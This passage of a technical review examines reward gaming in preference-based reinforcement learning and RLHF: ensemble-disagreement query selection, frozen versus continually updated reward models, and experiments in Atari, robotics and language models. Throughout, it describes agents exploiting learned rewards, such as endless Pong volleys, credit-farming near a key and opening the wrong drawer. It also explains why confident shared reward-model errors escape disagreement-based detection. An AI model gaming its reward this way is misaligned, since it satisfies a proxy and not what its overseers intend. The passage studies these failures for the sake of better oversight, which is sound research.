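The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the target lies within a simple family of policies, and that the labeller is accurate. If the labeller is biased, the policy converges on the biased preferences. The first batch must also be large enough to place the policy near the target, so the proof doesn't cover the case that matters most for gaming, where sparse early labels send the policy towards an exploit. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more labels early, when coverage is poor, and again late, when precision matters, whereas the 2017 schedule collected more only early.

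A loop might also need to seek out unfamiliar answers. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) adds an exploration bonus and proves, for linear rewards, that the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that growth in proportion to $\log T$ is possible without a bonus. Its algorithm compares an answer from the current policy with one from the starting policy, which incidentally avoids pairs in which both answers contain the same new exploit.

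The KL penalty makes this possible because it keeps the probabilities of every candidate for the best policy within a factor $e^{\eta}$ of the starting policy's, where $\eta$ is the inverse of the penalty's strength. The same factor multiplies Wu and colleagues' bound. Kim and colleagues put the usual penalty strength between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes $\eta$ between 10 and 100 for rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor is about 22,000 when $\eta$ is 10 and has 44 digits when $\eta$ is 100, so at common settings the theorem puts no useful limit on how much a policy can lose before the labels correct it.

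## Choosing clips where reward models disagree

Random sampling is slow to catch a new exploit because most of the clips it picks show behaviour that people have already judged many times. With the disagreement rule in Christiano and colleagues' algorithm, labellers might see the exploit sooner.

Using a model's uncertainty to choose which examples people label is called active learning, and its usual purpose is to save labels. The 2017 paper likewise aims to satisfy the human with as few queries as possible. It credits continuing feedback, not the choice of queries, with stopping the agent from exploiting the reward model. The claim that disagreement also exposes exploits therefore needs separate support.

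### The 2017 procedure

The algorithm keeps an ensemble of three reward models, called predictors, which differ mainly in their training data. For each predictor, it draws $N$ pairs at random with replacement from the $N$ labelled pairs, so each training set repeats some pairs and omits about 37% of them. The algorithm normalises each predictor's output separately and averages the three to produce the agent's reward.

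Choosing queries takes four steps:

1. Draw ten times as many pairs of clips as the labellers will see, all from trajectories of the current policy.
2. For each pair, compute each predictor's probability that a person will prefer the first clip.
3. Compute the variance of these probabilities.
4. Send the pairs with the highest variance to the labellers.

With $K$ predictors, forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and mean forecast $\bar p$, the variance is

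$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - \bar p)^2.$$

Scoring the extra candidates takes computing time but no human time. Every candidate comes from the current policy, so selection can show people a rare exploit sooner but can't reveal one that the agent hasn't tried yet. For this reason, some later methods collect human feedback on imagined behaviour. Christiano and colleagues called their selection rule "a crude approximation", and in some of their tests it did worse than random choice.

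### Unfamiliar behaviour and confident mistakes

Suppose there are three candidate pairs and time for one query. On a split pair, the forecasts are 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05, with a variance of 0.135. On a toss-up pair, they are 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, with a variance of about 0.0003. In the exploit pair, one clip shows an exploit that every predictor scores highly and the other shows ordinary play. The forecasts are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, with a variance of about 0.00002. The rule selects the split pair and ranks the exploit pair last, with a variance about 6,000 times smaller than the split pair's.

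The toss-up pair rightly ranks low. The predictors agree that the two clips are about equally good, so a person's choice between them would be close to a coin flip and add little information. Disagreement is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could remove, and there is almost none about this pair.

The exploit pair also ranks low, but this time because the predictors are confident and wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. It gives each answer a score $r$ with an interval $r \pm \beta u$, where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\beta$ sets the width. It calls a prediction "confident" if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap, and "confident false" if the person also prefers the answer with the lower score. Scores of 5 ± 0.5 for an exploit and 1 ± 0.5 for ordinary play are a confident false prediction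 if people prefer the ordinary play. Choosing pairs with high variance finds behaviour that the predictors have not learned to judge, but can miss behaviour that they all misjudge in the same way.

Selection by variance can even keep such an exploit away from labellers longer than random sampling would. In the worst case, every pair containing the exploit ranks below every pair without it. If the exploit appears in a fraction $q$ of clips, a fraction $(1-q)^2$ of pairs don't contain it. If labellers see only the top tenth of the ranking, these pairs can fill that tenth until $(1-q)^2$ drops to 0.1, when the exploit appears in about 68% of clips. Random queries would have shown labellers the exploit long before then. In real rankings, the two kinds of pairs overlap more than this.

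### The case for disagreement as a defence

The argument for the method is that new exploits often arise in situations that few labelled clips cover. If the reward models disagree in those situations, the method sends clips of the strange behaviour to a labeller while it is still rare.

Choosing clips by disagreement could greatly raise the chance of catching a new behaviour. Late in a run by Ibarz and colleagues, ten randomly chosen clips gave a 10% chance of catching a behaviour present in 1% of clips. If a disagreement rule had instead chosen the ten from a hundred clips, and had ranked any showing the new behaviour first, the chance would have been $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

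In *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014), a five-fingered robot hand learned to grasp a box filled with metal bars. A person rated a grasp only when the reward model's estimate of its value was uncertain. Two trials needed 6 and 12 ratings. In the third, a thumb joint failed after about 80 attempts, and the robot could no longer reproduce its good grasps. It tried different ones, and because the reward model had no ratings for anything similar, the number of queries rose to 27. With the new ratings, the robot learned to grasp the box again. This was a single case involving a broken joint rather than an exploit, but it illustrates how uncertainty-based selection can collect more ratings when behaviour becomes unfamiliar.

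Their reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical model designed so that its uncertainty grows with distance from the rated examples. Three neural networks have no such guarantee. They share an architecture and most of their labels, so they may extrapolate in the same direction. In the earlier example of answer length, the longer answer would also win in every resampled training set, so all three predictors could learn the same error. How often this happens in real ensembles is an empirical question.

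Even when the predictors disagree about an exploit, a labeller may not see it, because harmless novelties and confusing clips also produce disagreement and can be selected instead. The variance is measured for a pair of clips, so an exploit may reach a labeller only because it was paired with another clip that the predictors disagreed about.

Optimisation creates a less obvious difficulty, because the policy maximises the average of the three predictors, which favours errors they share. Suppose the predictors score one exploit at 10, 1 and 1, and another at 7, 7 and 7. The first averages 4 and the second 7, so training pushes the policy towards the second, which the selection rule is least likely to pick because the predictors agree on it. Averaging gives some protection against a single predictor's mistake, but the exploits that still score highly are disproportionately those on which the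 predictors vary little.

Resampling partly helps once someone has labelled a clip of an exploit that the predictors agree on. A new label has about a 25% chance of entering all three training sets, a 5% chance of entering none, and a 70% chance of entering one or two. In that last case, if the label changes the predictors trained on it, they start to disagree with the others, and the rule can then select more clips of the same exploit. Disagreement can't be relied on to supply the first label, which is a reason to keep some random queries.

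### What earlier methods counted

The 2017 algorithm scaled up earlier work on much smaller problems. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), an agent demonstrated one new policy at a time, and an expert said whether it improved on the best so far. The primary goal was a competent policy, and an accurate reward was only a means to it. In tests with a program in place of the expert, a couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting doses in a simulated cancer treatment.

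To choose what to demonstrate next, Akrour and colleagues considered all the linear reward functions that fitted the rankings so far. This helps with novelty, because the single best-fitting function gives no credit for reaching situations that are absent from earlier demonstrations, while others that fit equally well may do so. If $U_w(x)$ is the value of behaviour $x$ under reward function $w$, and $x^*$ is the best behaviour so far, their ideal choice maximises the expected utility of selection,

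$$\mathrm{EUS}(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\max\big(U_w(x),\, U_w(x^*)\big)\big].$$

They used an approximation in practice, because computing this average exactly was intractable.

Daniel and colleagues replaced rankings with numerical ratings and a search over every possible behaviour with a choice among outcomes the robot had already produced. One of the rules they tested, the upper confidence bound, nominates the outcome with the highest

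$$\mu(o) + \kappa\,\sigma(o),$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted reward, $\sigma$ its uncertainty and $\kappa$ a weight. Another, probability of improvement, maximises

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(o) - f(o^*) - \xi}{\sigma(o)}\right),$$

where $f(o^*)$ is the value of the best rated outcome, $\xi$ is a margin and $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. The robot asked for a rating only if its uncertainty was also large compared with the noise in the person's ratings.

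Christiano and colleagues name both works as forerunners, but their own rule considers only uncertainty, measured by ensemble variance, whereas the earlier rules also considered how good a behaviour looked. Leaving this out may matter little for label efficiency, but it removes the most useful clue to reward gaming, because an exploit by definition has a high predicted reward. The older rules would at least have made an exploit that the model overrated a candidate for a query, although Daniel and colleagues' uncertainty threshold would still have prevented the query if the model was confident.

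### Other selection rules

Several alternatives use the same forecasts differently. The simplest selects the pair whose average forecast is closest to even, which is the pair with the highest entropy:

$$H(\bar p) = -\bar p\log_2 \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p).$$

Entropy can't distinguish a real toss-up from a split among the predictors, because the average forecast is 0.5 in both cases. Mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the predictors' average individual entropy:

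$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k).$$

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compares this measure with a simplified version of the 2017 rule. Each predictor votes for a clip, and disagreement is $v(1-v)$, where $v$ is the fraction of votes for one of the clips. With three predictors and no ties, disagreement can only be 0 or 2/9, so this version too would treat the split and the toss-up alike.

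| Pair | Forecasts | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.135 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Toss-up | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |
| Exploit | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.0011 |

Mutual information gives small disagreements more weight when the predictors are nearly certain, so it ranks the exploit pair just above the toss-up, but the split pair still scores about 400 times higher.

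Christiano and colleagues wrote that queries should ideally depend on the expected value of information, meaning how much better the agent could do once it had the answer. For a choice between $x$ and the current best $x^*$, with an error-free answer, this is

$$\mathrm{VOI}(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(U_w(x), U_w(x^*))\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}_w[U_w(x)],\, \mathbb{E}_w[U_w(x^*)]\big).$$

Suppose all three predictors value the current best behaviour at 5. A new behaviour valued at 9, 4 and 2 averages 5, but the expected maximum is 6.33, so the answer to a query about it is worth 1.33. The predictors also disagree about a behaviour valued at 4, 1 and 1, but that answer is worth nothing because the agent would reject the behaviour either way. Ensemble variance could still spend a query on it. An exploit valued at 10 by all three predictors also has zero value of information, because they agree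 that it beats the current best, so even the ideal rule would not query it. Akrour and colleagues' rule ranks candidates by the expected maximum alone, which they call the expected utility of selection. The exploit scores 10, the highest of the three, so the rule would show it to the expert.

Dueling Thompson sampling also leads to behaviour that looks good. It draws two reward functions at random from those the data leave plausible, which for an ensemble can mean picking two predictors, and compares the answer that scores highest under each:

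$$y_1 = \arg\max_y \tilde r_1(y), \qquad y_2 = \arg\max_y \tilde r_2(y).$$

If both draws pick the same answer, the algorithm needs another rival for it. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, take the winner of one draw and choose its rival separately. The rival is either another strong answer or the one whose chance against the winner is most uncertain,

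$$y_2 = \arg\max_y \mathrm{Var}\big[p(y_1 \succ y)\big],$$

and a setting $\alpha$ mixes the two criteria. An exploit that every plausible reward function puts at the top would appear in every such query. The purpose of the method is to save labels, however, and catching exploits would be a side effect.

The same holds for a rule in Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They look for pairs with a large difference in quality, because such pairs make good training data for language models. Their DeltaUCB rule selects the pair for which one answer's optimistic score most exceeds the other's pessimistic score:

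$$\arg\max_{j \neq j'} \big[(r_j + \beta\sigma_j) - (r_{j'} - \beta\sigma_{j'})\big].$$

Unless $\beta$ is large, this would rank the exploit pair above the split pair, whereas ranking by variance does the opposite. But the answers in their pipeline come from a fixed pool of 30 language models, none of which is being trained against the reward model, so the rule has not been tested on a policy that is learning to exploit the reward model.

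Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, designed their queries for gaming from the outset. A person writes a rough reward function $r_{\text{proxy}}$, and the method learns a correction $g$ from comparisons. In each round it trains a policy to maximise the corrected reward and then asks for comparisons between

$$\tau_1 \sim \pi^*_{r_{\text{proxy}}+g} \quad\text{and}\quad \tau_2 \sim \pi_{\text{ref}},$$

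one trajectory from that policy and one from a reference policy that someone supplies in advance. The basic version needs no estimate of uncertainty. If the policy has adopted an exploit, the exploit turns up on one side of the comparisons however confident the reward is, and ordinary behaviour stands on the other. This is the pair that ensemble variance ranks last. When the expert rejects the trajectory that the proxy favoured, the training loss prefers to lower its score instead of raising the other's. The comparisons also cover whole trajectories, so they can catch harm that develops too slowly for a two-second clip.

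The reference policy doesn't need to perform well, but if it uses the same exploit as the policy it is compared with, the comparison reveals little. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore include an optional fallback that compares the two policies whose difference is most uncertain, among those that are still plausible.

### Asking about uncertainty or penalising it

Researchers also use ensembles to keep a policy away from uncertain behaviour, and it is easy to confuse this with query selection. If $m$ is the predictors' average score for a behaviour and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, a penalised policy trains on

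$$m - k\sigma,$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the 2017 algorithm the policy trains on $m$ itself, and disagreement affects only what people see.

If every predictor gives ordinary play a score of 3, the exploit with scores of 10, 1 and 1 has a higher average, 4, so the 2017 agent will pursue it until labels correct the reward. With $k = 1$, the penalty lowers the exploit's score to about −0.2, and the agent stays with ordinary play. The penalty takes effect at once and needs no human labelling, but it applies to good unfamiliar behaviour as well as bad. If the unfamiliar behaviour were really worth 10, the penalised agent would still avoid it, and only a query could correct the mistake.

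Penalising a policy for reward-model disagreement can interfere with using that disagreement to select clips, because the policy then produces less of the behaviour on which the models disagree. Some methods instead add a bonus for disagreement, which has the opposite effect. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes a more targeted search called Adv-RM, which trains a generator to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second does not. Unlike selection by ensemble variance, Adv-RM looks for high predicted reward, but it still depends on the two models disagreeing.

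An exploit with scores of 10, 10 and 10 triggers neither a query nor a penalty. The problem is worse with the algorithm in *AERO* (Singhal and Huang, 2026), which saves labels by letting an ensemble stand in for the labeller. The algorithm asks the labeller for a comparison when the predictors' votes are divided, but uses the ensemble's preference as the label when they agree closely enough. An exploit that wins every vote would therefore be labelled as preferred, and the policy would train on that label.

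## Game and robot experiments with continuing and fixed feedback

Two experiments provide most of the direct evidence that continuing labels prevent reward gaming. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared their algorithm with a version that received all its labels at the start of training. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. Both experiments used labels from a synthetic oracle, so they test whether labels free of human error can correct a reward model.

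### All the labels at the start

The 2017 comparison was an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure its contribution. The researchers removed the later queries but kept the number of labels about the same. Both versions used 700 labels for the simulated robots. For the Atari games, the version without later queries used 5,000 and the full algorithm used 5,500. The researchers averaged five runs on each robot task and three on each game. Without later queries, the labels covered only the behaviour of an untrained policy. In the full algorithm, only 175 of the 700 robot comparisons and 500 of the 5,500 Atari comparisons came from an untrained policy.

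Christiano and colleagues call the results of this version poor. They published learning curves instead of a table of final scores, and the only game they discuss is Pong. In Pong, an on-screen version of table tennis, a side scores when the ball passes the opponent's paddle. Some agents trained on the early labels learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

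The researchers attribute this to distribution shift. They argue that a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward, and that maximising that part can produce bizarre behaviour.

In Pong, the missing part was probably a reward for winning points. A policy that moves its paddle at random misses nearly every ball, so its clips contain many lost points and hardly any won ones. If the reward model scores a lost point at −1 and everything else at 0, winning 21–0 and volleying forever earn the same reward, so the agent gains nothing by attacking. An endless volley leaves the game score at 0, which is much better than the −21 for losing every point but well short of the 20 or so that the full algorithm reached.

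This is a mild case of reward gaming by the usual definition. The reward model failed to distinguish an adequate behaviour from a better one that rarely appeared in its training clips, which is less serious than rating a terrible behaviour as good.

Labels on random button-pressing are also a weak baseline. The ablation shows that labels on an untrained policy are not enough, but Christiano and colleagues conclude more broadly that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning". A stronger fixed baseline would spread the same 5,000 labels over agents at every skill level and collect no more. It could distinguish two explanations that the ablation can't. If it matched the full algorithm, the benefit would come from labelling skilled play, regardless of when the labels were collected. If it did worse, that would suggest that each agent finds its own errors in the reward model, which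 only labels on its own behaviour can correct.

### A finished reward model, frozen

Ibarz and colleagues tested fixed feedback under much more favourable conditions. They first trained agents with online labels on nine Atari games, for 50 million steps and with three runs per game. They then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This reward model had been trained on labels from skilled play as well as early play. The new agent also had the finished model from its first step, whereas the original agent had started with a much cruder reward. The game should therefore have been easier for the new agent to learn.

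The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained online, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The researchers plotted one run for each of these three games. In each run, the reward from the model kept rising while the game score fell sharply, because the agent had found loopholes in the learned reward.

The failures are striking because online training worked well on some of these games. In the version that also derived automatic labels from human demonstrations, agents averaged about 52,000 points in Private Eye, compared with 42,500 for the same learning algorithm trained on the game's true score.

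All three games are hard to explore and have long stretches without points. Ibarz and colleagues connect the loopholes to timing. They found that the learned rewards matched the true ones better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so an agent could exploit a reward that arrived at slightly the wrong moment. Suppose an agent picks up a key worth 100 points near the end of a 25-step clip. The label shows that the clip was the better one, but not which step earned the points, so the reward model may give part of the credit to the approach. This does little harm if the agent always goes on to take the key, but an agent can also collect that credit repeatedly by approaching, backing away and approaching again.

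Continuing to collect labels during training could close such a loophole. The oracle would rate a clip of the agent hovering near the key equal to any other clip without points, so the reward model would have to learn to reward picking up the key instead.

A reward model's fit to its labels was a poor predictor of whether an agent could exploit it. Ibarz and colleagues compared the training loss with the lowest loss possible given the number of ties, since even a perfectly predicted tie has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss stayed fairly close to this minimum. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, yet Enduro was not among the games where the frozen reward failed badly. When points are rare, many pairs are ties, and a reward model can predict ties well without learning precisely what earns points.

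Online training also produced the temporary drops in game score mentioned earlier, but persistent reward gaming appeared only with frozen feedback. Ibarz and colleagues take this as evidence that online feedback is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games.

That claim applies only to errors that the labels can correct. In Seaquest, a submarine must surface for air, and the agents did not learn to do so in any of the set-ups. The oracle applied a small penalty when a game ended, but an agent that stayed underwater more than made up for it with the extra time it had to shoot. Comparisons also did not convey how much more the game awards for bringing a full load of divers to the surface. With online labels, agents averaged about 500 points, against 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the true score. More labels of the same kind would not have changed the incentive, because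 the oracle would have applied the same small penalty.

The frozen-model test also stopped the labels and replaced the original agent with a new one at the same time. A new agent makes its own early mistakes and explores differently, so it can reach situations that the original agent never visited and nobody labelled. Two further runs would have separated the effects of the two changes, one with the original agent continuing on the frozen reward and one with a new agent starting on the finished reward but with fresh labels.

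### New agents on old rewards

McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the change of agent more closely. They trained a reward model alongside one agent, the sampler, then froze the model and used it to train a second, randomly initialised agent, the relearner. Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is rewarded for speed and penalised for effort.

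Every HalfCheetah reward model was trained on 2,000 comparisons of randomly chosen clips, collected in 50 equal rounds. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five relearners on each. Longer sampler training made the samplers better and the relearners worse, even though the number of labels stayed the same.

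McKinney and colleagues suspect that the labels covered too little unskilled behaviour. Each round had 40 comparisons and lasted 20,000 steps at the smallest budget and 160,000 at the largest. If a sampler needed a million steps to run well, all 2,000 comparisons at the smallest budget would come from the period when it was still learning. At the largest budget, it would run well after about six rounds, so only about 250 comparisons would show it learning and the other 1,750 would show skilled running. In one example with the largest budget, the clips were concentrated at high rewards. A reward model trained on such clips may distinguish good running from excellent running but give poor guidance to a policy that is still learning to run.

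This supports the suspicion about the 2018 test. A new agent can fail because the labels were collected on the old agent's behaviour as it learned, even if the old agent would have remained safe on the same frozen reward. The problem could be worse for the 2017 Atari algorithm, because by the end of a run its label buffer no longer held any comparisons from the untrained policy.

A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues points to a different cause. In a 20-by-20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separated an inside room from an outside room, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. Samplers spent most of their time inside, so the reward model had few labels for the outside room and sometimes scored cells there too highly. Some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but nearly as many did substantially worse and earned almost no reward.

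For the relearners in this grid, the researchers directly calculated the best policy under the learned reward (with a small allowance for randomness), so poor guidance early in training can't explain the failures. They occurred because the learned reward was wrong in cells the sampler rarely visited. An old agent left on that frozen reward would be safe only until it explored far enough to find those cells.

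Averaging five reward models solved the problem in this grid. Every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' performance hardly changed. If the five models' errors in an unlabelled cell were independent, averaging would shrink their typical size by a factor of $\sqrt5$, so a false peak would be less likely to exceed the real reward. This benefit comes from averaging, not from choosing queries by disagreement. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model, so an ensemble might have prevented some of their failures without new labels.

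It is uncertain how far these results apply to Atari. McKinney and colleagues note that their tasks have simple rewards and that the failures in Atari may have another cause. The pattern also varied among their own tasks. In a smaller 10-by-10 grid, giving the sampler more practice did not harm the relearners, although a formal measure of the difference between the learned and true rewards got worse.

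Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a similar retraining test in 2025 with better results. Their method, described earlier, learns a correction to a human-written reward function. They trained new policies on the final corrected rewards in simulators of traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. The new policies came close to the best achievable return in all three, with about as much training as the earlier policies had received during the correction process.

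The researchers then kept training. Performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. The new insulin policies had got through early training without trouble, so the unfamiliar behaviour of a policy early in training is an unlikely cause. More plausibly, longer optimisation took them beyond the behaviour that the labels had covered. The insulin result is the better evidence that stopping the labelling can itself lead to gaming, though it comes from one task and three random seeds.

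### Recent work with fixed rewards

Research on robots and simulated control in 2025 and 2026 supports the finding that agents exploit frozen rewards, but it seldom isolates the timing of labels. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, fine-tuned robot policies on Robometer, a frozen reward model that scores camera images of a robot at work against a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Before fine-tuning, it succeeded in 17.2% of simulated trials and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers compared training on Robometer with training on the simulator's own measure of task completion, with five runs of each:

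| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm. In 120 trials per reward, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those trained on task completion and 8.3% for the policy before fine-tuning.

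Robometer seemed accurate by the usual test. It ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures were attempts that achieved little and were easy to recognise. It ranked a success above a wrong-drawer opening only 54% of the time. Luo and colleagues explain the result with the same $e^{r/\lambda}$ reweighting as in the earlier example of three answers. With invented scores of 0.6 for a success, 0.55 for a wrong drawer and 0.2 for any other failure, and with $\lambda$ at 0.5, successes go from 17% of trials to 28% and wrong-drawer openings from 14% to 21%. Wrong-drawer openings increase even though the reward model prefers successes, because both replace low-scoring failures.

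The older experiments detected gaming from a low or falling game score. The Robometer runs would have passed that test because task success rose. A claim that online training had no persistent gaming is therefore weaker if it is based only on scores.

Continued labelling might have exposed the problem in the drawer task. By the end of training, a quarter of the trials involved the wrong drawer, so a person watching ten random trials would have had a 94% chance of seeing the error at least once. But Luo and colleagues found a repair that needs no labels. They re-rendered each trial with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original position, then scored the new images, so that opening the wrong drawer earned no credit. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9.

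Freezing the reward model isn't always harmful. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a test in which the reward model learns from early experience and then stays fixed while the policy keeps training. True performance collapsed in Absent Supervisor, a small grid world. Fixing the model was adequate where it had already learned the true reward from the early data. In one run, however, the policy drove its predicted return far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed, and this failure barely showed in the average over runs.

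The reward model in that test learned from a flawed reward signal in the environment rather than from human comparisons. The researchers froze it because further training would have taught it to include the bonus that the agent was exploiting. Updating a reward model during training helps only if the new labels are closer to the true standard than the model's current predictions.

Fixed feedback remains attractive because people can stop giving it before the agent finishes training. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people rate an agent in real time, and a reward model built from their pooled judgements guides the rest of its training. How well such methods work depends heavily on the behaviour in the data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that low-quality datasets severely limit existing methods that learn control from a fixed set of preferences. Its own method did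 better, but regions that rarely appeared in the data still limited its performance on one navigation task.

Continuing feedback can also make performance unstable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the 2017 algorithm as a baseline on the three simulators and on a grid world in which an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. As more preferences arrived, the baselines' true performance often oscillated or got worse, because a small change in the learned reward could produce a very different policy. Some baselines eventually matched the new method. But a real application would have no true score to plot, so the user could not easily tell a good round from a bad one.

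## Language-model experiments with repeated preference collection

For language models, labellers compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips, and developers usually update the reward model in rounds. In each round of this process, called iterated RLHF, a developer collects comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrains the reward model, and optimises the policy against it. The reward model stays frozen while the policy trains, so an exploit that appears early can spread for the rest of that training run before anyone labels it.

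Judging whole answers removes one weakness of two-second clips, because the labeller sees everything being judged. It doesn't help with faults that show only across many answers, such as starting every answer with the same stock phrase.

### What developers reported

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) retrained their reward models and policies about once a week on fresh comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) recount in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the reward models had been unreliable on high-scoring answers, which Bai and colleagues attributed to a lack of data in that range. An early policy seldom produces two excellent answers to the same prompt, so comparisons of its answers show little about how to rank excellent ones.

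In *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues at Meta (2023) gathered comparisons on the latest version of their chat model before starting each new round of training. They explained that each version wrote different answers from the last, and that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike its training data.

A developer can check that loss of accuracy directly by testing an old reward model on new answers. A series of improving versions is much weaker evidence that fresh labels prevented gaming, because other things change between versions. For example, the Llama 2 team kept collecting more comparisons and added a second training algorithm in the later rounds. A proper control would be a model trained for the same length of time on the same number of comparisons, all from the starting policy.

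Bai and colleagues trained two models with the same settings and equal amounts of data. One used only their original comparisons, and the other used a mixture that included comparisons of later models' answers. Crowdworkers preferred the second model, but crowdworkers had also supplied the training labels, so an exploit that pleased them would have counted as an improvement.

### Four rounds with a gold reward model

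Wolf and colleagues measured gaming directly, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. In each round, the current policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset, and the gold model picked the better one. They trained a new proxy reward model on these choices, then trained the policy on the proxy for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies 70 or 160 million. They ran every configuration for four rounds, using eight random seeds for all but one configuration, which had four.

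The researchers set the KL penalty at 0.0001 per nat, so a policy that moved 200 nats from its start lost only 0.02 points of reward. This penalty is at least 100 times weaker than the settings Kim and colleagues call usual. The experiment is therefore closer to a stress test than to ordinary practice, since almost nothing except the reward model constrained the policy.

In the first round, gold scores collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original starting policy no longer collapsed in this way, whichever of three methods the researchers used to combine old and new comparisons:

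| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Number in round four | Gold scores in round four |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds together | 4,000 | Highest, especially from 50 to 200 nats |
| Equal samples from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round alone |
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Lowest of the three, but positive even at high KL |

Keeping all the labels worked best, which is evidence against discarding old ones, as the 3,000-label Atari buffer did. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labels' variety from that of their number. Wolf and colleagues connect the advantage to the earlier finding that larger training sets reduce overoptimisation. They also tried sampling so that each prompt appeared exactly once, which made little difference.

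The latest-round-only method is more informative about the effect of fresh labels. Its reward models in rounds one and four were trained on the same number of comparisons, and the policy restarted from the same point. The main difference was that the round-four comparisons came from a policy that had already been optimised. This was enough to prevent the collapse, so the benefit of iteration can't come only from having more data. This method was also the one run with four seeds.

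The first round was a weak baseline, however, because its reward models were trained on only 1,000 comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Wolf and colleagues did not report a run that collected 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy in one round, so it is unclear how much of the gain from keeping every round's comparisons a developer could get without repeating the loop.

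McKinney and colleagues' relearners often failed after a similar restart, but they started out acting randomly, while a restarted language model can already write a passable answer.

### Combining old reward models

A developer can also carry information forward by keeping the old reward models. Wolf and colleagues compared using the latest model alone with three ways of combining all the models so far: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their parameters to make a single model.

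Averaging scores across successive reward models can preserve an early model's mistake. Suppose the first model gives an exploit 9, the three later ones give it 1, and all four give an ordinary answer 2. The exploit's average is 3, so it still ranks above the ordinary answer. Using the lowest score instead gives the exploit 1, so the ordinary answer ranks higher. But this also allows one model's mistakenly low score to rule out a good answer.

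With proxies of 70 million parameters, combining models was not clearly better than using the latest one. With proxies of 160 million, taking the models' average or lowest score improved results substantially, almost to the level reached by keeping all the comparisons. Unlike in the 2017 ensemble, each model learned from a different policy's answers, and disagreement between the models was not used to choose what to label.

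### Where the improvement stopped

Most methods improved little after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. In the best configuration, the gap between average proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but an average can hide problems among the highest-scoring answers, which affect the policy most.

Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled each set of scores to mean 0 and variance 1 and computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. In every round, this distance eventually rose again as the policy moved further from its starting point, and it rose fastest in the first round.

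A rise in this measure is a sign of trouble, but a low value doesn't guarantee that the proxy and gold models agree, because the measure compares the two collections of scores as wholes rather than answer by answer. If the proxy scored three answers at −1, 0 and 1 and the gold model scored them at 1, 0 and −1, the collections would match perfectly even though the rankings were reversed.

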